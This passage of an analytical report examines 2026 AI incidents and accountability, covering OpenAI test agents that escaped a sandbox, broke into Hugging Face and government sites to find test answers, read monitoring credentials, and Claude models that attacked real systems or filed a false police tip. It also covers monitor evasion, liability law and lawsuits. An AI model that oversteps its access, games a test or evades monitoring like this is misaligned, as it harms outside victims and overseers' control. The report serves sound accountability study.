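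Governments can also misuse their power. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work*, argues that companies already have internal safety systems and need independent standards and audits more than a regulator under White House control. An administration that can block any model could favour its friends, and the industry had reason to worry about this in 2026.

The main objection is that the companies assess their own work and profit from a favourable assessment. The OpenAI executives who received warnings about monitoring had all the knowledge they needed, but cited the release schedule in response. Robin Jia, a colleague of Narayanan's, is sceptical about relying so heavily on self-policing when more capable models will make failures more serious. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the Federal Communications Commission, argues for going beyond it in *Why AI safety requires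 more than industry self-regulation*. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center thinks nothing will work without regulation, strong liability and an end to the race.

The argument from knowledge supports letting companies help design the tests, but it is a weak reason to let them grade the results, since an outside examiner can use a test someone else wrote. The argument from speed supports letting a company stop a release on its own authority, which no law prevents. Neither argument justifies withholding the grades from the public.

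Financial audits show how little that last step would require. A listed American company hires and pays its own auditor, much as the accord proposes. But the auditor works to common standards, a public board inspects large audit firms, and investors can read the auditor's signed opinion. Congress created that board in 2002, after Enron's collapse. The six signatories could copy part of this arrangement in January without any new law, by publishing their auditors' names, the standard each auditor used and whether each company passed.

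## How AI incidents are detected, reported and stopped

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got into other organisations' computer systems during training or testing. Each was an AI incident, an event in which an AI system causes harm or takes a harmful action that its developer did not intend. Audits might have prevented some of them. Once an incident is under way, the damage depends on how quickly people respond.

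### Who can do what

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and gets into a water company's billing system. Somebody has to notice, work out which agent was responsible, tell those affected, order the agent stopped, repair the damage and publish the lessons.

If an AI agent breaks into a water company's systems, both the agent's developer and the company can notice. The developer has a record of everything the agent did, but the company sees only strange logins that could easily be a human intruder's, so identifying the agent depends mostly on the developer. Stopping it also depends mostly on the developer, unless the model is open-weight, in which case nobody can switch off every copy. A government can order a developer to stop a model, but only if it knows about the problem. The water company has to do most of the repairs, although it did nothing wrong.

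### Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models got out through a flaw in a shared internal tool. They inferred that the model-sharing platform Hugging Face might hold the answers and broke in to get them. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) called the models "hyperfocused" on solving the test. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible.

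The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from controlling part of one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours, according to OpenAI's technical report.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who noticed or acted |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team |
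| 27 June | A security tool flags suspicious activity | OpenAI's on-call staff, who let the test continue |
| 5 July | Unusual activity comes to light after the shared tool crashes | OpenAI responders, who open a security incident and rebuild the tool |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detects and contains them |
| 16 July | The break-in becomes public | Hugging Face |
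| 19 July | Agents set off another alert, inside OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI's monitoring tool |
| 20 July | The two companies connect their investigations | OpenAI, with Hugging Face's help |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible | OpenAI |
| 25 July | Training and use of the research model stop | OpenAI |
| 26 August | Detailed reports appear | OpenAI and the outside evaluator METR |

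OpenAI noticed signs of trouble three times before its agents broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the staff who handled the June alert, 13 days before the break-in, decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. Alerts are common in security work and most lead nowhere, so the decision looks worse now than it did then. But a colleague's team had already seen agents online when they weren't supposed to be, and OpenAI had no rule about what to do next.

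The problem was difficult partly because it belonged to no single team. Security staff look for intruders, but OpenAI's own agents carried out this break-in. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue, and only later as a case of models using forbidden methods to solve hard tasks.

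On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. Three days later, it learned that its agents were the attackers. The companies made the connection when OpenAI found stolen credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced. The discovery might have taken weeks longer if Hugging Face had kept quiet or kept poor records.

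thezvi, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, gives OpenAI some credit for disclosing quickly once it knew, while noting that Hugging Face had by then reported the hack to the authorities. That seems about right. OpenAI could have said nothing until its investigation was complete, as it later did with Australia.

During the clean-up, Hugging Face tried to use frontier models to analyse the more than 17,000 events it had logged during the attack, but the models' safety filters unexpectedly blocked some of the work, according to The Record. It used its own open-source models instead. Because the filters can't distinguish victims from attackers, developers have good reason to approve trusted defenders in advance. OpenAI approved Hugging Face only afterwards.

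Even stopping the model took time. OpenAI halted the test on 20 July, shut down most of the model's other work by 23 July, and found one more version still running on 29 July.

Under the procedure OpenAI has since adopted, its monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting dangerous behaviour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they should pause the activity. This response is fast enough to help against agents that need 13 hours to take over a network. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have caught the agents more than a day before the break-in, but it made this estimate knowing exactly what to look for.

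METR has since tested the monitoring as it stood in July. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), it reported several ways an agent could avoid detection. It also found that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning, a major type of training, when the tests began. OpenAI now monitors all such training for its most capable models.

### The Medicare portal

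In mid-August, while reviewing old training runs because of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI discovered that its models had also entered Australian government websites in June. In the worst case, OpenAI had asked a test model how much the government spends per person on skin medicines in Victoria. The model couldn't find the figure, so it broke into a Medicare statistics service, took internal files and login credentials, and left its own files behind. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the other three agencies as the Victorian health department, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and a national health data institute. OpenAI said the models took no records about individual patients or crimes.

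The Medicare break-in happened on 18 June. OpenAI reported it on 10 September in a five-paragraph email to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) relays the Guardian's reporting on what followed. Somebody read the email on 11 September. Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber defence agency, on 15 September, and first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September. Earlier in September, the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, had met Sam Altman. Marles said Altman did not mention the break-in.

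For about 58 days, nobody knew about the incident. OpenAI then knew for 26 days before Australia did, and the government had the email for another 12 days without asking OpenAI a question. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He was right, but the longest delay came before anyone at OpenAI had noticed the incident, and a stricter reporting deadline would not have shortened it.

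OpenAI said it had wanted to give the agencies a detailed account after completing its investigation, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. In July, it had shared preliminary findings one day after linking its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, but that break-in was already public.

Services Australia has also been slow to report breaches. Between 2018–19 and 2024–25 it reported 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator, 117 of them at least 50 days after it knew, according to an audit described in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts reveal further delays in Canberra over the OpenAI case. On 27 July the Australian Signals Directorate was urging care with AI agents because of what had happened to Hugging Face, according to GovTech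 Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* (2026). An agent had broken into an Australian government portal more than five weeks before that date.

OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered questions at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. Pearlman (2026) notes in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that the company avoided full publicity because Altman did not attend.

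The government then accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. One is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which is weaker than requiring it. The government is also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent such incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties".

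PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* also examines the government's own escalation procedures and how agencies share information. This may prove the more useful part, because a law requiring OpenAI to report within 72 hours will achieve little if the report goes to an inbox that somebody checks once a day and nobody replies for eleven days.

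### American government websites

On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways, collecting Census data and information from two Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sites. The SEC information was already public, and OpenAI found no sign that the agents had used the commission's accounts or changed anything. Reading a public web page is much less serious than breaking into Medicare, and OpenAI fairly pointed out that notifying an organisation doesn't mean there was a security incident.

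Transluce, an outside research lab, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had made a crude, unsuccessful attempt to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. According to Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, Transluce found this partly by examining data the agents had left on the open web, and it told OpenAI about some of its findings. It also found suspicious activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce departments and several states' websites, but could not clearly trace all of it to OpenAI.

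*OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that these events took place without OpenAI's knowledge and that Altman admitted disclosure had "not been as fast as we would have liked". Former officials had warned in August that autonomous agents might intrude on government systems (DiMolfetta, 2026, *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*), so preparing for this did not require unusual foresight.

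Developers could make attribution easier by having their agents identify themselves to every website they visit. Such labels would probably have helped here, because most of the activity on these sites was careless rather than stealthy, though an agent that ignores its other limits might drop the label too.

Two independent searches can also be used to estimate how many cases both missed. Suppose OpenAI and Transluce had each found ten cases and five were the same. Each search would have caught half of the other's cases, which suggests a total of about 20 (10 × 10 ÷ 5), including five that neither found. The real total would probably be higher, since blatant cases are easier for both to find. A regulator could run this calculation if both organizations gave it their lists.

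### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic made its first disclosure on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's. By 9 September it had reported four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where anyone might have downloaded it.

The cause differed from OpenAI's. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and carried on recklessly, although believing a target to be fake is a reasonable excuse for attacking it. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. UK government testers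 reported a separate incident.

On 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, about actions Claude took on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Usually Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. No regulator had demanded this precaution, which significantly limits the evaluations because many useful tasks involve the internet.

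In one of these cases, which involved no hacking, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website in July. The police system marked the tip as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". A convincing tip that named a real person could have led detectives to question someone innocent well before Anthropic noticed.

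Google and Meta confirmed similar incidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Four frontier companies were affected within months. All of them were giving capable agents hard tasks in environments that did not fully contain them, so one company's carelessness can't explain the pattern.

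### How long it took

The table takes 10 July as the start of the Hugging Face break-in and 15 August as the day OpenAI found the Australian cases.

| Incident | Until the developer knew | Then until it told those affected | From event to public | Had the target noticed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 10 days | Same day | 6 days | Yes |
| Medicare statistics | 58 days | 26 days | About 98 days | No |
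| Victorian health department | 7 to 11 weeks | 26 days | 13 to 17 weeks | Not reported |
| New South Wales crime statistics | 7 to 11 weeks | 34 days | 13 to 17 weeks | Not reported |
| National health data institute | 7 to 11 weeks | 40 days | 13 to 17 weeks | Not reported |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | About two months, including telling the police | | 10 to 14 weeks | Only as spam |

The fastest case by far was the one at Hugging Face, a technology company that has a capable security team and caught the intruder itself. A small town's water company would be more like Services Australia and would have to rely on the developer to catch an intruder.

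### Why the damage was limited

Nobody is known to have been hurt in these incidents. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models or datasets, and the companies published much of what outsiders know about the incidents. This record is better than critics would expect if they assumed that companies simply hide their failures.

The agents at Hugging Face had administrator-level access, but the damage was limited mainly because they used it to look for test answers. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. An agent with the same access and a more destructive aim could have altered files that many other developers download and build on.

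The same agents also got into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, according to Sabin, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. A more capable model trying to avoid detection might have switched the monitoring off. The record is therefore weak evidence about future models, although the new monitoring and stricter isolation should make these particular incidents less likely to recur.

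### What governments can do

Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. In 2025 it reported funding of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the center's predecessor in 2024, roughly an eighth of the British figure. Both governments set up these bodies to work through voluntary agreements with developers, without the power to seize records or order a model offline.

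The British institute had already found that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol could increasingly sustain long, complicated hacking operations, a result OpenAI cited in its July statement. But spending a few weeks testing what a model can do doesn't show what thousands of its copies are doing at night, which only the developer was in a position to monitor.

The American officials who delayed GPT-5.6 were worried about misuse of a product, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026). The model that did most of the damage was never going to be released as a product, and Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that Europe's rules may not cover it either. California's 15-day reporting duty probably wouldn't have applied, because it covers a loss of control only if someone is killed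 or injured.

Public records of AI incidents are sparse. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that compiles incidents from news reports, so it can't include any that journalists haven't heard about. Its machine-written entry *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) combines the OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic cases in a way that could lead readers to think all three companies' models had attacked Hugging Face.

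Aviation handles incidents much better than the AI industry does. US airlines must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of an accident immediately. The board has about 400 staff, can subpoena evidence and publishes its findings, though it can't fine anyone or write the rules. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, did similar work after the Hugging Face incident, but only because OpenAI gave them access. An equivalent board for AI could start small. Its most important power would be to obtain a developer's logs without the developer's consent.

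### The channel between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents. A prompt call could prevent retaliation for an accident. For example, if an American company's test agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network, Chinese officials would see an attack from American servers and might take it for a deliberate operation.

However, a call can't come before the incident is discovered. OpenAI didn't know about the Medicare break-in until 58 days after it happened, so nobody in Washington could have warned Canberra before then. The channel would work better if each country also required its developers to report cross-border incidents to their own government within hours.

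Convincing the other government is harder, because a government that had ordered an attack could use the channel to call it an accident. The agent's logs would be the most convincing proof of an accident, but sharing them would also show the other side what the model can do and how it does it. The two governments might get around this by letting a few technical experts from each side inspect selected records, which they would need to arrange before an emergency.

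Emergency calls between governments also work only if someone answers. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, its defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart, who declined the call. Washington and Moscow have long sent each other hourly test messages over their hotline, which at least confirms that the line works and that someone is monitoring it.

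## Who answers for harm when many parties contributed

Several people at OpenAI might have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. Executives had received a warning about monitoring, on-call staff let a suspicious test continue, and someone maintained the internal tool that the agents used to escape. None of them wanted the attack, and each can blame the others.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He argued that because so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the results.

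Thompson preferred to judge each person by what they did or failed to do, and by whether they had a good excuse, such as ignorance they could not have avoided. He thought the two usual solutions fail. One blames whoever is at the top, who may have known nothing about the decision and can turn "taking full responsibility" into a ritual without consequences. The other blames the whole organisation, which treats the official who objected the same as the one who overruled her.

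This kind of blame doesn't have to shrink when more people share it. If five guards each walk past an unlocked prison door, each has failed completely. Thompson also rejected the excuse that somebody else would have done the same. Frontier companies use a version of this excuse when they say that a rival would build the model anyway. That may show that one company would achieve little by stopping alone, but it doesn't change who built the model that did the damage.

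### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that we hold people responsible for a machine because they know how it will behave and can control it. A machine that learns changes its own behaviour after it leaves the factory, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that holding either of them responsible would be unfair, and that society must give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't fill.

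Thompson's problem arises because too many people could be blamed, while in Matthias's there may be no one suitable to blame. Matthias's problem is rarer than it looks, because people can often foresee the kind of harm without foreseeing the details. A man who lets a tiger loose in a market can't predict whom it will bite. OpenAI could not have known which flaw its agents would use, but it was testing their hacking ability without the usual safety filters. California's attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

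### Cause, blame and compensation

Both problems are easier once we separate causing a harm, being to blame for it and owing compensation. An accident in Tempe, Arizona, shows how much these can differ. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. The software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking, and the safety driver was not watching the road.

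All of these failures helped cause Herzberg's death. Uber settled with members of her family within weeks of her death, and prosecutors later decided not to charge the company. Only the driver was held criminally responsible, pleading guilty to endangerment in 2023.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls people like this driver "moral crumple zones", because they absorb the blame for a system they only partly control. Ordinary users can end up in the same position. *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* (Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado, 2025) argues that a small notice telling people to check a chatbot's answers shifts that work onto them, while the chatbot's confident tone discourages them from doing it. The paper accepts that some users deserve blame, such as lawyers who cite invented cases in court. But unlike a lonely teenager talking to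 a companion app, a lawyer has a professional duty to check.

The separation also provides a reply to Matthias, who thought the gap affected legal liability as well as moral blame. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or to face another legal remedy for it. It doesn't always depend on fault, so someone can be liable even when no one is to blame. Someone who keeps a tiger generally has to pay for the injuries it causes, even if the cage was well built. An employer pays for a delivery driver's careless accident even if the employer did nothing wrong. In the United States, a small tax on each vaccine dose funds payments for certain rare injuries, and the injured person doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless.

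There are reasons to investigate who was at fault as well as compensate victims. A bereaved family may want someone to admit what went wrong, and a fund that pays quickly and quietly could leave a careless manager in the same job.

### Is some unaccountability built in?

Some researchers think that no rule could fill every gap. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, argue that certain combinations of people, systems and institutions make accountability for AI unachievable "regardless of effort". They searched an academic database in March 2026, screened the 472 results, followed up citations, and kept 15 papers. They also re-examined 27 interviews with AI professionals that they had conducted for a wider project. In both, they marked passages describing why nobody could answer for a harm, and sorted the reasons into nine groups:

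- too many actors share responsibility, or a powerful one escapes it
- nobody can punish the actor at the centre of the case
- the rules are unclear, or the people building AI don't know them
- outsiders can't understand or trace the system's decisions
- the AI system has no moral understanding
- AI works or changes faster than people can oversee it
- people shift the blame to others or to the machine
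- companies present AI as inevitable or beyond control
- the pursuit of profit or speed crowds out accountability

Nguyen and colleagues describe four forms of the problem of many hands. Responsibility can spread within an organisation, along a supply chain, or through AI systems that create and train other systems. In the fourth form, market power shields a company from rules that nominally apply to it. Together, these forms cover both parts of the critics' argument about frontier companies, that their power is concentrated and responsibility for harm is diffuse.

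A developer with market power can also spread responsibility among weaker parties by refusing to accept it. If a hospital has no good alternative to one developer's model, the developer can write a contract that makes the hospital pay for mistakes. The hospital may then pass some of that cost to its software supplier.

However, the evidence for this link is thin. Nguyen and colleagues marked 563 passages, of which only 13 concerned market power, compared with 48 on diffusion within organisations and 48 on diffusion between them. They warn that these counts show how much support a theme has in their material, not how common it is in the world.

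Nguyen and colleagues place the conditions that produce unaccountability on a scale. At one end are problems that people can fix now, such as a company that has never decided who is in charge of a model's safety. In the middle are problems that need new laws or different incentives. Accountability is unachievable only at the far end, where the problem is that an AI system can't experience punishment or remorse.

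Few victims need the software to feel remorse. One interviewee compared harm by AI to a dog bite, for which the victim sues the owner. Nguyen and colleagues agree that the law can shift accountability to people by making them liable regardless of fault, or can restrict the system's use. Their phrase "regardless of effort" applies only under the existing arrangement of people and institutions, which a legislature can change.

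Their main example supports this more modest reading. OpenClaw is a free program for running AI agents. An agent built with it offered code to a volunteer who maintains a popular software library, and when he rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him. For more than a week nobody could identify the person running the agent. Nguyen and colleagues found 17 of their 20 detailed conditions in this case, though they concede that choosing such an autonomous system may have raised the number. A rule linking every agent to a registered owner would have removed the worst difficulty, which was identifying the person responsible for running it.

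### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours with the help of Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time.

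President Trump publicly blamed Iran for the school strike. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, a French summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but delayed a related review of the intelligence, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cites CNN. In July, members of Congress demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek.

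Outsiders know about the causes mainly from officials who worked on the internal review and spoke to Bloomberg. They listed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan's headline presents this as the Pentagon blaming AI, which is more than the officials reportedly said.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in this one, The Next Web reported.

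These statements could all be true at once. Software can work as its maker intended and still pass on an old record that describes a school as a military building. A developer may be unable to see what its model does on a classified network. An officer can make the final decision without a recent photograph to check.

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Many teams worked in parallel, and planners may have prepared some targets months earlier, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school. People outside the investigation also can't say whether Maven proposed the school as a target or only processed one that people had already chosen, whether Claude handled any information about it, or whether a warning reached the person who approved the strike. It is unclear whether AI caused the error or only removed time an analyst might have used to catch it. Targeting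 staff were misled by outdated intelligence long before they had AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners relied on faulty maps and databases.

If the reports are right, old data and hurried checking helped cause the deaths, and the military, which chose the target, bears the most responsibility. Palantir and Anthropic would share the blame if they knew their systems were unreliable for this work and sold them anyway, but there is no public evidence of that.

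The families' prospects for compensation are poor. American law bars most lawsuits against the government over combat or over harm done abroad, and courts have extended much of this protection to military contractors. The Pentagon can choose to pay families, but they would have great difficulty forcing it to. In the Minab case, investigators may be able to say who was at fault while nobody may have to pay compensation, which is the reverse of the situation that worried Matthias.

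### What a company expects to pay

A company that could cause a disaster has less reason to prevent it if it would pay for only part of the damage. The amount it should expect to pay is

p × q × the smaller of L and A

where p is the chance of the harm, q is the chance that the company is liable if the harm happens, L is the loss, and A is the company's assets and insurance. The smaller of L and A matters because nobody can collect more than the company has.

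If the chance of harm (p) is 1% and the loss (L) would be $1 trillion, the expected loss to everyone is $10 billion. If the chance that a court then holds the company liable (q) is 50% and the company's assets (A) are $100 billion, it expects to pay 1% × 50% × $100 billion, or $0.5 billion, which is a twentieth of the expected loss. The share is this small because the company has only a 50% chance of being held liable and could then pay only a tenth of the loss.

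Suppose better monitoring would cost $1 billion and halve the chance of disaster. It would save society $5 billion on average but save the company only $0.25 billion in expected payments, so a company that cared only about money would not buy it.

Liability works much better for ordinary accidents. If a chatbot's bad medical advice causes $10 million of harm, the same company can easily pay. Only q then weakens its incentive to take care, so it would buy any precaution that costs less than half the harm it prevents.

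The incentive could be stronger than the formula implies, since the company would also lose its customers and probably its independence after a disaster. Some frontier companies could raise far more than $100 billion, and BP survived paying roughly $65 billion for the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. But much of an AI company's value lies in expected future profits, which might vanish just when victims needed the money.

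Having more contributors makes q smaller. If agents from three companies were active in a hospital's network on the night it failed, each company can say that another's agent caused the failure. Courts have sometimes worked around this problem. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court allowed women harmed by a drug their mothers took in pregnancy to recover from its manufacturers according to each one's market share, even though the women couldn't tell which manufacturer had made the drug their mothers took. This approach would suit an industry with a handful of developers better than one with hundreds.

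### Four remedies

Strict liability makes a company pay for harm it caused, even without proof that it was careless. This would help people harmed by AI because the best evidence of carelessness is usually in the developer's own logs. The developer would be more likely to be held liable, though the victim would still have to show that its system caused the harm. Strict liability is harder to justify when a criminal deliberately misuses a model, since the developer would be paying for someone else's crime.

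Joint and several liability lets a victim collect the whole sum from any one of the parties at fault, which must then try to recover the other parties' shares from them. For example, a hospital patient might suffer $10 million of harm, and a court might assign 70% of the fault to a software firm, 20% to the model's developer and 10% to the hospital. If the software firm is bankrupt and each party pays only its own share, the patient gets $3 million. With joint and several liability, she can collect all $10 million from the developer or the hospital.

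California courts used this rule against three companies that had promoted lead paint, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. One objection is that a rich company may pay for a poor one's mistakes, but that risk could also give the developer a reason to check which firms it sells to. The rule adds nothing in the trillion-dollar example if the loss would bankrupt everyone involved.

Compulsory insurance raises A and gives an insurer a reason to inspect the company before an accident. Owners of American nuclear plants must each buy $500 million of cover and contribute to a shared pool if an accident costs more, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Since every owner may have to pay for another's accident, each has a reason to care how the others run their plants. AI insurers would have a much harder job because they have little history on which to base prices. If they charged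 careful and careless developers the same, insurance could weaken the incentive to take care.

Executives can also have personal duties, backed by the threat of a fine, a ban or prison, which doesn't depend on the company's wealth. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over food stored in a rat-infested warehouse. He had not put the food there, but he had the authority to fix the problem and had failed to do so. Under the same test, a chief executive who ignored a warning about monitoring would be liable unless they had no power to act on it.

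Plaintiffs have begun to name executives as defendants. *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a complaint filed by the law firm Edelson PC in California, lists Sam Altman alongside OpenAI's corporate entities. Naming an executive doesn't prove that they are responsible, and companies often cover their executives' legal costs. A badly written duty for executives might lead them to avoid hearing about problems, so it should require them to ask about problems.

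| Remedy | What it changes | Expected payment in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | $0.5 billion | The company bears a twentieth of the risk |
| Strict liability | q rises to, say, 90% | $0.9 billion | Payment still stops at A |
| Joint and several liability | Who pays when another party can't | $0.5 billion | No help if everyone is bankrupt |
| Compulsory insurance | A rises by, say, $50 billion | $0.75 billion | Hard to price |
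| Personal duties | What executives themselves stand to lose | $0.5 billion | May produce a scapegoat |

Strict liability and insurance together would raise the expected payment to $1.35 billion, still far below $10 billion. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professor Gabriel Weil, proposes making up the difference with punitive damages after smaller accidents. A company that caused a near miss would pay for having risked a disaster as well as for the harm it did.

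If our company had a 20% chance of a $50 million accident that came close to disaster, and courts always held it liable, they would have to add about $47.5 billion in punitive damages to cover the missing $9.5 billion. That would be 950 times the actual damages, and the Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the actual damages will be constitutional. For the very largest risks, the law therefore has to rely mainly on duties that apply before any harm occurs.

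### The suits over Hugging Face

Hugging Face has not sued OpenAI, but others have. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, filed a suit in San Francisco on 29 September 2026, according to ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). LASST claims that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, which forbids knowingly entering a computer system without permission or causing someone else to do so. It is asking for a court order against further hacking, not damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

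Since 1 January 2026, California law has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm" (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). This closes much of Matthias's gap in that state, but a company can still argue that its system didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was also at fault.

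LASST still has to show that OpenAI acted "knowingly". OpenAI did not learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until a week after the break-in ended. LASST argues that the company already knew hundreds of agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The complaint also cites METR's finding that some agents described their conduct in their reasoning as "out of scope and unethical". It is unclear whether a court would treat what an agent recorded in its reasoning as something its developer knew.

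The other difficulty is that LASST was not the victim. The law on autonomy covers harm "to the plaintiff", and LASST's claimed injury is the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and the public. California courts have accepted diverted staff time as an injury in some unfair-competition cases, but a court could decide that these hours are too remote from the hack. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, called Hugging Face the "obvious potential plaintiff" and said there were structural reasons for its inaction. One such reason may be that a company whose business depends on AI developers doesn't want to fight one in court.

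The state does not have this problem, because its attorney general can sue on the public's behalf. On 16 November, Rob Bonta sued OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation, alleging that they had misled the public about safety and created a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares. He is asking the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

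Bonta's complaint says OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the agents sometimes reached the names, birth dates and addresses of employees at other organisations. If the court counted one violation per incident for each of the two defendants, penalties for 80 incidents would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it instead counted a violation for each of a million misled users, the penalties could reach billions. The orders and the surrender of profits may matter more than penalties of either size.

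*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit seems to single it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The first point is true but is a poor defence, because it supports suing the other laboratories too more than it supports excusing OpenAI.

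### The suit to stop frontier development

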